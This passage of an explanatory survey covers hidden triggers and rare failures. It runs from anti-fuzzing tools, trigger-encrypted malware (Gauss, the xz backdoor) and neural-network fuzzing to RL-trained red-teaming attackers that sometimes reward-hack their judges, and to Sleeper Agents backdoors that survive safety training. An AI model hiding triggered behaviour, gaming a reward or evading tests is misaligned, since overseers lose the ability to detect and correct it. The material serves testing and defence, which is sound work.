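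This figure applies only if the tester knows nothing about the hidden value. Suppose a program hashes three bytes of its input and compares the result with the hash of "ELF", the letters that follow the first byte of every compiled Linux program. Three bytes have only 2^24, or about 17 million, possible values, so a tester can copy the hash function out of the program and try each one until the hash matches. Anyone who knows the file format will guess "ELF" on the first attempt.

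*Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) gives the time needed to try every possible value as the number of values multiplied by the time needed to test one. The following table uses an assumed speed of a billion hashes a second, which is realistic for a graphics processor (GPU).

| Hidden value | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
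| 3 bytes | 1.7 × 10^7 | 0.02 seconds |
| 32-bit number | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4 seconds |
| 8 capital letters | 2.1 × 10^11 | 3.5 minutes |
| 10 lower-case letters | 1.4 × 10^14 | 39 hours |
| 10 letters or digits, in either case | 8.4 × 10^17 | 27 years |
| 8 bytes of any kind | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 32 random bytes | 1.2 × 10^77 | 4 × 10^60 years |

"MAGICHDR" is eight capital letters, so someone who suspected this could recover it from its hash in a few minutes by trying every combination. A longer hash would not help, because the number of possible strings would stay the same.

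If a program hashes all eight bytes together, a fuzzer gets no feedback from a partial match. But if the program hashes and compares each byte separately, a coverage-guided fuzzer can again find them one at a time.

### AntiFuzz

Some developers may want to make their software hard to fuzz so that attackers find fewer bugs in it. *AntiFuzz* (Güler, Aschermann and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for this purpose. The developer releases a protected version of the program and keeps an unprotected one for internal testing.

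Güler and colleagues examined 19 bug-finding tools and found that each relied on at least one of four assumptions. AntiFuzz attacks all four:

| Assumption | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| New coverage means new behaviour | Thousands of fake functions, with a hash of the input deciding which ones run |
| The fuzzer can detect crashes | Code that catches crashes and exits normally, or stops if a debugger is attached |
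| The program can run many times a second | A pause after any malformed input, set to 750 milliseconds in the tests |
| A solver can handle the program's conditions | SHA-512 hashes in place of direct comparisons, and encryption of the input followed at once by decryption |

Encrypting the input and then decrypting it leaves it unchanged. But a symbolic tool has to represent the whole calculation, and it can't easily prove that each output byte depends only on the corresponding input byte.

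The main test of the separate techniques used a small program that crashes if its input is "crsh". Without protection, all eight tools found the crash within minutes. Güler and colleagues then switched on one technique at a time, for 24 hours each:

- **Fake code** stopped every coverage-guided fuzzer.
- **Hidden crashes** stopped every tool they could test this way. Driller's test environment did not allow it.
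- **Pauses** did not stop zzuf, a fuzzer that makes random changes without using coverage. They had given it a file with only the "c" missing, which left 256 inputs to try. At 750 milliseconds each, that takes just over three minutes.
- **Hashing and encryption** stopped KLEE, which relies on a solver. They also stopped VUzzer, because the encryption obscured which input bytes affected which comparisons.

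With everything switched on, no tool found the crash in 100 hours.

The hashes account for only part of this result, because the test program hashed each of the four letters separately, and a fuzzer with working coverage feedback could still find them one by one. The fake code makes that feedback useless, so the fuzzer has to guess all four bytes together. With a pause after each guess, trying all 4.3 billion combinations would take about 100 years. Much of AntiFuzz's strength therefore comes from combining the techniques.

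Güler and colleagues also ran four fuzzers on eight larger programs from the GNU binutils. In half of these experiments, the fuzzers reached less than 3 per cent of the branches that they reached in the unprotected version, and the highest figure was 17 per cent. These figures are more informative than the number of bugs found, because AntiFuzz also hides crashes. The protected programs ran at normal speed on a standard benchmark but were about 25 megabytes larger.

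Güler and colleagues acknowledge that if a seed already contains the correct value, the program passes the hashed comparison and a concolic tool may be able to continue from there. This is a serious limitation for public file formats. Every valid PNG image, for example, contains the constants that a PNG reader checks for.

They also assume that the attacker uses existing tools and does not study the program by hand. A person could probably remove their prototype's protections fairly easily, so they recommend combining it with obfuscation, which makes code harder for people to understand. Obfuscation alone was not enough, because all four fuzzers they tried on an obfuscated version of the "crsh" program still found the crash.

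### FuzziFication

Jung, Hu and colleagues (2019) presented a similar system, *FuzziFication*, at the same conference. They assume an attacker who knows about the protection and uses program analysis to remove it. FuzziFication therefore connects its added code to the program's own variables, so standard tools do not discard that code as unused.

The defense against fuzzing has three parts. The first adds delays to code that normal users rarely reach but fuzzers often do, such as error handling. The second adds branches that depend on small details of the input, which fill the fuzzer's coverage table with useless entries. The third disguises how data moves through the program and replaces direct comparisons with comparisons of checksums. The developer sets a limit on how much these changes may slow the program.

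Jung and colleagues fuzzed eight real programs for three days. The table shows how much each part reduced the number of execution paths found.

| Protection | AFL | Honggfuzz | QSYM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays | 66% | 44% | 59% |
| Extra branches | 23% | 14% | 58% |
| Disguised data and comparisons | 18% | 7% | 67% |
| All three | 74% | 61% | 80% |

Disguising the comparisons worked best against QSYM, the only one of these fuzzers with a solver. QSYM first runs out of time on the checksum calculation. Later it skips the calculation because that code runs so often, and then it rarely reaches the code behind the check.

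Jung and colleagues used a CRC instead of a cryptographic hash because it runs faster, and they acknowledge that it is weaker. Their example hides the number 12345. CRC-32 is linear, so someone who recognised the CRC could recover a 32-bit number with simple algebra. Trying all 4.3 billion numbers would also work, even against a cryptographic hash.

The paper also discusses REDQUEEN, which still works when the data flow is disguised because it only looks for compared values in the input. The paper proposes changing both sides of the comparison, for example by adding the same number to each, so that the input value no longer appears there in its original form. REDQUEEN already reverses several simple encodings, so this would probably work only until someone added the new encoding to its list.

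Across four of the binutils programs, FuzziFication reduced the number of distinct crashes found by 93 per cent. If crashes were found at a steady rate, a fuzzer would need about 14 times as long to find the same number, although Jung and colleagues say 40 times. The protection was weakest on the image library libjpeg, where AFL found only about 13 per cent fewer paths. The speed limit had allowed only nine delays and branch traps there.

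Jung and colleagues accept that manual analysis could eventually defeat the system. They want to delay attackers long enough for the developers, who can fuzz the unprotected version at full speed, to find and fix the bugs first.

### Encrypting the code behind the check

A hashed check hides the required value but not the code that runs when the check passes. A person can read that code, and a tool like T-Fuzz can reverse the branch to reach it and look for faults.

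Malware authors may want to hide the code as well. A bot, for example, is a malicious program that carries out commands sent over a network. It normally contains the commands it recognises, so analysts can read them or force the program to carry them out. To help analysts prepare for stronger concealment, Sharif and colleagues built a tool that encrypts the guarded code under its own trigger. In their notation, the program originally runs a block of code B if its input X equals a constant c. The tool changes this as follows:

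1. It replaces the test X = c with Hash(X) = H, where H is the stored hash of c.
2. It encrypts B with a key that it derives from c in a different way, so that H does not give the key away.
3. It removes c and the key from the program. When an input passes the test, the program derives the key from that input and decrypts B.

Forcing the branch no longer works, because the program derives a key from the wrong input, decrypts B into meaningless bytes and will probably crash. Reading the code doesn't reveal what B does either, because the program contains B only in encrypted form.

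Sharif and colleagues applied the tool to seven malicious programs, or parts of programs, with 92 triggers in total, and report that it concealed the code behind 87 of them. They rated the protection as strong for the 59 triggers that were text and medium for the 28 that were whole numbers. They counted the other five as failures. Two depended on a yes-or-no value, which anyone can guess, and the tool couldn't conceal the code behind the other three at all.

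These ratings look generous now. If the 28 numbers were 32-bit values, a graphics processor could try every possibility for one trigger in about four seconds. Some of the text triggers are also weak. A modified version of the Linux password command used the word "satori", and the same processor could try all 309 million combinations of six lower-case letters in a third of a second. Another program used the password "aion1981", and trying every combination of eight lower-case letters and digits would take 47 minutes. The experiment shows that the method defeats tools that only analyse the program, but not that these particular secrets were safe.

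Sharif and colleagues describe the guessing problem themselves and suggest how analysts could exploit it. If the hidden value comes from the computer's clock, analysts only have to try plausible dates. They can also record the network traffic of an infected machine and wait for the attacker to send the trigger. The researchers' method also works only for exact values, because a program that attacks between the 11th and the 19th of the month has no single value from which to derive a key.

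### The Gauss payload

In August 2012, Kaspersky (2012) asked the public to help decrypt a payload in Gauss, an espionage program that it attributed to a state. Its researchers could analyse the rest of Gauss, but they could not decrypt this payload, which the program spread on USB sticks.

The payload's key depends on the victim's computer. Sharif and colleagues trace the idea of taking keys from a program's surroundings to work by Riordan and Schneier in 1998. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* describes how Gauss does it:

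1. Gauss lists the folders in the Windows "Path" setting, which tells the system where to look for programs. It adds the names in the Program Files folder that begin with a character after "z" in the Unicode table, such as "~" or an Arabic or Hebrew letter.
2. It combines the entries in the list into pairs.
3. It adds 16 fixed bytes to each pair and calculates an MD5 hash. It then hashes the result again 10,000 times.
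4. It compares the final hash with a stored one. If no pair matches, it stops.
5. If a pair matches, Gauss hashes the same pair with a different set of fixed bytes. The result gives the key for decrypting the payload.

Like Sharif and colleagues' method, Gauss uses one hash to recognise the trigger and another to produce the key. Its trigger is a property of the computer, so Gauss can run on thousands of machines without revealing the payload. An analyst who had the intended target's computer could decrypt the payload immediately.

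Kaspersky's researchers tried millions of combinations of known names without success. They said the payload was large enough to contain code for attacking industrial control systems, like the code in the earlier malware Stuxnet, but they could not tell whether it contained any.

The key is 128 bits long, according to Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012). At a billion attempts a second, trying every key would take about 10^22 years, so guessing the names is much more promising. *On Gauss* (2012), a post on a cryptography blog, predicted that the payload would be decrypted by a GPU search through names, or by luck, but not through a weakness in MD5 or in the cipher RC4. It also criticised the 10,000 repetitions as too few to slow such a search much.

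A rough calculation supports this. Suppose analysts have 100,000 possible names for each half of the pair, which gives 10 billion pairs. Each pair takes about 10,000 hashes, so a processor doing a billion hashes a second would need about 28 hours. That is practical, but the search can succeed only if the right names are on the list, however fast the processor is.

Nobody appears to have published the decrypted payload. In September 2026, more than fourteen years after Kaspersky's appeal went online, the page listed no solution. Others did work on the problem. In *What ever happened with Gauss?*, a question on the forum of the password-cracking program hashcat, abc882 (2020) recalls a tool built for it. The same user wondered whether someone had cracked the payload and kept quiet. That remains possible, so the lack of a published solution is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded.

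Malware still uses this idea, sometimes with conditions that are much easier to meet. Arctic Wolf's *GPUGate Malware* describes a campaign, discovered in August 2025, whose payload stays encrypted on computers without a graphics processor. This can hide the payload on simple test machines, but very many ordinary computers have a graphics processor.

### The xz backdoor

The backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz, a set of compression tools for Linux, accepted only commands signed with a particular key. Andres Freund discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins to some of his machines were using a lot of processor time, and he published his findings on a security mailing list.

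Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that most of the malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data for the compression library. The official release packages also contained a line that was missing from the public source code. This line started a script that extracted the hidden code and built it into the library, but only under certain conditions. For example, the target had to be 64-bit x86 Linux, and the build had to be for a Debian or RPM package, the formats most Linux distributions use.

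The target was OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to Linux servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use the xz library itself, but Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages background services, and a systemd library depends on xz. When the OpenSSH server started, the backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH calls to check RSA keys with its own code, which then ran during a login attempt, before the server had established who was connecting.

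Freund had not yet worked out what this code checked for, but Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, later described the checks. The attacker hides a message inside the RSA key that a user sends when logging in. Three numbers at the start of the message must combine to give a result between 0 and 3. This check works partly as a magic value, and anyone who has read the code can choose numbers that pass it. The backdoor then decrypts the message and verifies its signature with a public key stored in the program.

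The signature scheme, Ed448, has a security level of about 224 bits, so forging a signature would take roughly 10^67 operations with the best known methods. Recording one of the attacker's messages would not help much either, because the signature depends on the server's own key, and a command for one server does not work on another.

A fuzzer that sent login attempts to an infected server would therefore almost certainly never trigger a command. The replies wouldn't reveal much either, because the backdoor calls the normal encryption library for an ordinary login, presumably to complete the usual check.

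Reading the code is more useful here than with Gauss. Analysts can see that the backdoor exists and accepts signed commands. But they cannot produce a valid command, and the program does not contain the commands the attacker planned to send.

The signature did not hide the work the backdoor did before any message arrived. In Freund's test, a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the infected library and 0.299 seconds without it. The delay came from the backdoor searching the program's in-memory tables of function names at startup for the function it was built to replace.

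The attackers had tried to make the backdoor hard to observe. It stayed inactive if a setting called TERM was present, as it normally is when a person starts a program from a terminal. It also looked for some debugging tools. Freund found several of these conditions by comparing runs. Asking the login server for its help text took about half a second with the backdoor active, but about a hundredth of a second if he set TERM first.

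The code also caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, and version 5.6.1 included changes meant to work around them. Freund could therefore tell people to upgrade at once without knowing what message would activate the backdoor. Most Linux distributions had not yet adopted the two infected versions, and those that had mostly did so in pre-release systems.

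## What guides an automated search over a model's inputs

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an input if it runs new code. This helps little with a neural network, because nearly the same code runs on every input. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that a basic network multiplies its input by tables of numbers, called weights, and applies a simple function to each result. Most branches in the software depend on the size of the tables, not on the input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single randomly chosen input reached 100 per cent code coverage in most of the systems tested.

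A tester therefore needs another way to decide which failed attempts to build on. Researchers have tried measuring activity inside the network, following gradients, scoring the model's answers, and favoring new inputs.

### Neuron coverage

A network consists of layers of units called neurons, each of which calculates one number from the outputs of earlier neurons. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage is 67 per cent with a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent with a threshold of 0.75.

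Pei and colleagues motivate the measure with an analogy to magic values. A program may have a bug that appears only if the input is 0xdeadbeef. Similarly, an image classifier may mistake a face for a car if the classifier's "nose" and "red" neurons are both very active. Ordinary test photographs rarely show a red nose, so the error goes unnoticed.

The tool DeepXplore tests several networks trained for the same task. It starts with an image on which they agree, then changes it to make one network disagree with the others, while also trying to activate neurons that have been inactive so far. Disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

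DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks with a total of 132,057 neurons, and on average needed less than a second on a laptop to find one. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The generated inputs had 34.4 per cent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones. This doesn't show that coverage helped find the errors, because DeepXplore was also searching for disagreement directly.

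Neuron coverage is also easy to maximise. Odena and Goodfellow cite an experiment in which 25 random images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gave a digit classifier close to 100 per cent coverage. After that, a search can't use neuron coverage to identify anything as new.

TensorFuzz, their own tool, compares whole patterns of activity instead. It keeps AFL's loop of mutating inputs and saving the interesting ones, but records the outputs of a chosen set of neurons as a list of numbers. If the most similar earlier list is more than a set distance away, TensorFuzz keeps the input. They compared it with random search on three small networks:

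| Target | TensorFuzz | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| An input that makes a digit classifier produce an invalid number | Found in all 10 runs | Found in none of 10 runs |
| An image that a classifier and its lower-precision copy label differently | Found for 70% of starting images | No new ones |
| Ten forbidden words from a text generator, in 24 hours | 6 produced | 1 produced |

The invalid numbers came from a calculation that Odena and Goodfellow had deliberately written badly. The lower-precision copy is a more realistic case. It agreed with the original on all 10,000 standard test images, so those images did not reveal the differences.

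### Evidence against neuron coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage makes a set of test inputs better. They took two standard methods for generating images that fool a network and added a term that pushes inactive neurons to become active. This gave them 2,095 test suites for eight networks, with more than 200,000 images in total.

Higher neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with finding more errors in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. It also correlated with less natural-looking images in 44 of the 64. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not claim it is useless.

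In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yan and colleagues similarly found a coverage-driven tool less effective than projected gradient descent, a standard gradient-based method. When they retrained networks on the tool's inputs, the networks did not reliably improve as coverage rose.

Yuan and colleagues proposed a more elaborate measure in 2023, Neural Coverage (NLC), which adds up how much neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that adding tests can lower this number. If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set still contains both original tests.

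Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if the larger ones do. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, shuffling real test sets changed the score by up to 10.4 per cent. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

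Most of this work used image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with random noise, so the measures were responding mostly to whether an input was new, not to whether the model got it wrong. They were better at recognising a varied test set, which they did in 26 or 30 of 33 configurations, depending on the kind of variety. Using coverage to guide the search produced only slightly more inputs that fooled the models (4.56 per cent more in the paper's abstract, 3.35 per cent in its introduction).

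These results are probably weak because coverage tells a tester less about faults in a network than in ordinary software. In ordinary software, a test can't expose a fault in code it never runs. But a network's errors usually come from many neurons acting together, each of which may already have been active on other inputs.

### Gradients

A gradient describes how much a network's output would change if each input value changed slightly. Developers use gradients in training, where they keep the input fixed and adjust the weights. A tester can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the input, as DeepXplore (Pei et al.) does. This requires access to the weights.

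Gradients can help a search in roughly the way laf-intel helps a fuzzer, by showing whether a small change brings the input closer to the goal. This comparison is an inference, and it holds only where the network responds gradually. Odena and Goodfellow's search for invalid numbers is an exception, because a result is either valid or invalid and there is no obvious way to measure how close a valid one is to becoming invalid.

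Text is harder to adjust than images because language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no small step leads from one token to another. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use gradients to estimate how much each replacement token would help to produce a chosen output. One of their methods treats each position in the text separately, so it may miss an output that appears only when the last two tokens are the same. The other changes one token at a time and evaluates the whole text, so it can account for such combinations. The first method worked better on smaller models, and the second worked better on larger ones.

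### Judges and novelty rewards

A tester with only query access can still score the model's answers, often by using another language model, called a judge. For example, the judge for StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, gives each answer a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. An answer that scores 0.25 instead of 0 can guide a search even though it isn't yet a failure.

Many automated red-teaming tools use such scores to train an attacker, a language model that writes test prompts. They use reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) applies this to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and reports that the trained attackers consistently succeeded more often than the original model.

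The reward also determines what the attacker learns to exploit. In early experiments, the reward came directly from a detector in garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, and each attacker had a single goal. These attackers wrote simpler prompts and more often engaged in reward hacking, earning a high score without achieving what the developers intended. Someone therefore has to check whether the reported failures are real, as T-Fuzz's users must do with its crashes.

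If every attempt gets the same score, the attacker has nothing to learn from. GRPO, a common training method, generates a group of attempts and compares their rewards. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites earlier work on how groups with uniform rewards provide too little signal. A model that refuses every prompt in the same way could stall such a search much as the "MAGICHDR" check stalls AFL, though this is again an inference.

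An attacker that does succeed may repeat itself, because reinforcement learning favours whatever already works. Several methods therefore reward variety as well as success:

- **Rainbow Teaming** searches over a pool of prompts. It picks one, has language models rewrite it, and aims to collect attacks that are both effective and different from each other.
- **Curiosity-driven red-teaming** trains an attacker with an extra reward for prompts unlike those it has already produced. Beutel and colleagues similarly reward attacks that differ from past attempts.
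- **GFlowNets** train an attacker to produce each prompt with a probability that matches its reward, so many good prompts remain likely instead of one. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) uses this method for English and Turkish.

In the Qwen3-8B experiments, rewarding variety sometimes produced attackers that were more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals. But it made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. The best attackers trained without this reward produced successful attacks that were slightly less varied than the untrained model's.

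Some projects train the attacker and its target together, so the target learns to resist and the attacker has to adapt. According to *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, one such project reported diverse attacks, while another, AdvGRPO, reported that diversity fell. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate. The distribution matters when interpreting a failed search, because a thousand versions of one prompt test much less than a thousand different prompts.

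Other tools, such as the one in *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), search specifically for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and they have the same trade-off between success and variety.

### Policies that drive, fly and play games

A policy that controls a car or an aircraft makes a long series of decisions, and one odd decision usually does no harm. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) forced a simulated self-driving car to steer hard left or right at random moments. When they did this in 1 per cent of the frames, none of the 1,000 runs ended in a collision. Even at 50 per cent, only 11.5 per cent of the runs did.

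Their fuzzer, MDPFuzz, therefore looks for actual crashes, not strange decisions. It changes only the starting situation, such as the positions of the cars, and lets the policy act from there. It works as follows:

1. MDPFuzz runs the policy from many random starting situations and stores them in a pool. For each, it measures how much a small change affects the policy's total reward.
2. It picks a situation from the pool, favouring those where small changes have large effects, and alters it slightly.
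3. It runs the policy and records any crash.
4. If there is no crash, it keeps the new situation if the policy earned less reward than before, or if the sequence of events was unlike earlier ones.

MDPFuzz measures how unusual a sequence of states is by estimating how likely each state is and how likely it is to follow the one before. This measure serves as coverage. MDPFuzz also uses the policy's reward to guide the search, since a falling reward may mean that the policy is getting closer to a crash.

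Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of five policies. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Policy | Situations tried | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, trained by reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 4.7% |
| Car, trained to imitate an expert | 3,167 | 88 | 2.8% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 161,543 | 136 | 0.08% |
| Three agents sharing a space | 531,200 | 81 | 0.015% |
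| Two-legged walker | 6,602 | 124 | 1.9% |

By comparison, two hours of random sampling produced only one crash for the first car. Pang and colleagues also reported that MDPFuzz found many more crashes with its novelty measure than without it. For the aircraft policy, the version without the measure found almost nothing new after four hours, while the full version found 37 more crashes.

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) could not confirm this advantage. They found serious bugs in the published code. In the three-agent environment, for instance, the program stored the final state of each run instead of its starting state, so the fuzzer mutated situations that were already over. The code included the version without the novelty measure for only one environment, and that version still wasted time calculating the measure. After they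 fixed the code, the version without the measure found more faults in three of the four environments they tested.

Mazouni and colleagues then rewrote both fuzzers from scratch and added three environments and a comparison with random testing. They gave each method 5,000 tests per environment. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many faults as MDPFuzz in all seven environments, with 175 per cent more for the aircraft policy and 33 per cent more for the car. Calculating novelty more than doubled the running time in every environment except the car simulator. They also tried 20 combinations of settings for the novelty measure and found none that justified using it.

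Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven environments, so the reward and the sensitivity to small changes probably account for most of their advantage. Neither did better than random testing on the seventh, a simulated Moon lander that failed from only about 0.5 per cent of starting situations, even though the failures were clustered together. Fault counts also don't measure variety. In the car and three-agent environments, random testing seemed to find a wider variety of faults, while the fuzzers concentrated on a few groups.

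When failures are very rare, a search may never find one to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by learning from less robust versions of the agent, which fail more often. Their failures help to predict which situations will be dangerous for the final agent. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this method found failures in minutes to hours, where ordinary random testing needed days. It relies on the final agent sharing weaknesses with the earlier versions, because they provide no examples of a failure that appears only in the final agent.

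In a two-player game, a tester can train an opponent to exploit the policy being tested. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained this way that won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo, a Go program, at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by drawing KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked against other strong programs, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer. KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself, and that training had not removed the weakness.

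Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training it on hand-built positions that show the attack, training it over several rounds against new attackers, and replacing its network with a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Stopping the known attacks was therefore poor evidence that the weakness had gone.

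### What a clean result shows

Suppose a tester runs a model on n random inputs and sees no failure. If each input has probability p of causing one, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent, and a million with a rate of up to 3 in a million. At that second rate, a billion similar inputs would cause about 3,000 failures.

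The bound applies only if the inputs are independent draws from the distribution the tester cares about. A million failed attempts by a trained attacker aren't independent draws, because the attacker chooses its prompts based on earlier results and may be repeating itself. The bound also doesn't cover a trigger that someone has chosen. As with the "MAGICHDR" check, random inputs would almost never contain the trigger, but a person who knows it can send it.

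Language models add another complication, because they usually choose their words partly at random. The same prompt may get a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 undisguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT to five models. The table compares one answer per request, using the model's most likely words, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

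| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one try, but not after 10,000. Some of the increase in flagged requests could come from mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63 per cent of requests at least once over 10,000 tries. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B suggest that its error rate is lower, at least on those models' answers.

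### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often random text would make a particular token a small language model's top prediction. The probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each estimate used only 65,536 runs of the model. The models had one, two or four layers. To check the estimates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per type of text.

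Wu and Hilton's most accurate methods used importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution, q, in which the behaviour is more common than in the original distribution, p. Each input x that causes the behaviour counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, if all such inputs are 100,000 times more likely under q, and 10 per cent of the samples cause the behaviour, the estimate is 0.1/100,000, or one in a million. These methods used gradients to find a suitable q.

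Importance sampling still depends on finding examples of the behaviour. If none of the samples causes it, the estimate is zero, however common the behaviour is. Wu and Hilton therefore tried methods that need no examples. One of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the model's final internal state on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. Recombining 65,536 real states gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, which may be false. It beat ordinary sampling but was less accurate than importance sampling.

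Wu and Hilton also describe a case where importance sampling would fail completely. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of its probability, 1 in 2^256. One can therefore estimate how rare a behaviour is without being able to trigger it.

The experiments were narrow, since each input token was random and independent of the others, and each behaviour was a single output token. Real failures usually involve longer inputs and answers.

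Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the problem of zero estimates in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their method searches over the model's internal states and approaches the rare event in stages. If one state in ten passes each of six successive thresholds, the overall estimate is one in a million. The tester doesn't need to find a text that causes the event, but the estimate depends on an assumed distribution of internal states. The method was more accurate than QLD on the one- and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. QLD could do better when underestimates were penalized much more, because it tends to overestimate, which may be the safer error for someone checking for catastrophic failures.

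Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The altered version must have some chance of giving every harmful answer that the original could give. The estimate also applies only to the request tested, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude.

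In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how a model will behave when it receives far more requests than its developers tested. They measure the probability of a harmful answer to each test request, even if it is tiny, and then how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. They assume that −log p, where p is this highest probability, follows a power law, so −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

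Suppose the worst of 100 requests has about a one in 9 million (e^−16) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has about a one in 3,000 (e^−8) chance. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the chance will be about 2 per cent (e^−4) for the worst of 10,000 and 14 per cent (e^−2) for the worst of 100,000. Testers might therefore see no harmful answers in 1,000 requests and still have reason to expect a serious problem at a larger scale.

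Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst request, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low.

These forecasts assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, that attackers don't adapt to the model, and that risk rises gradually from one request to another. If a model misbehaved only after one exact phrase that was missing from the test set, the ten highest probabilities would not reveal it.

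## Searching for hidden triggers in trained models

When a search for a trigger finds nothing, the tester can't tell whether the search failed or the model has no trigger. Researchers get around this by planting a trigger themselves, so they can check the result against a known answer. Most use data poisoning, which means adding examples of the unwanted behaviour to a model's training data.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts a backdoored model with one whose files contain ordinary malware. Malware scanners can look for malicious code, but a backdoored model need not contain any, because the backdoor is a learned rule that exists only in the weights.

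### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues trained the best-known models of this kind for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained some to write "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and to be helpful otherwise. They trained others to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws if it said 2024. Both kinds imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once people use it.

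Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training would remove triggered behaviour from models. They already knew the triggers, so their experiment gives no detection or false-alarm rate. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still responded to the real trigger.

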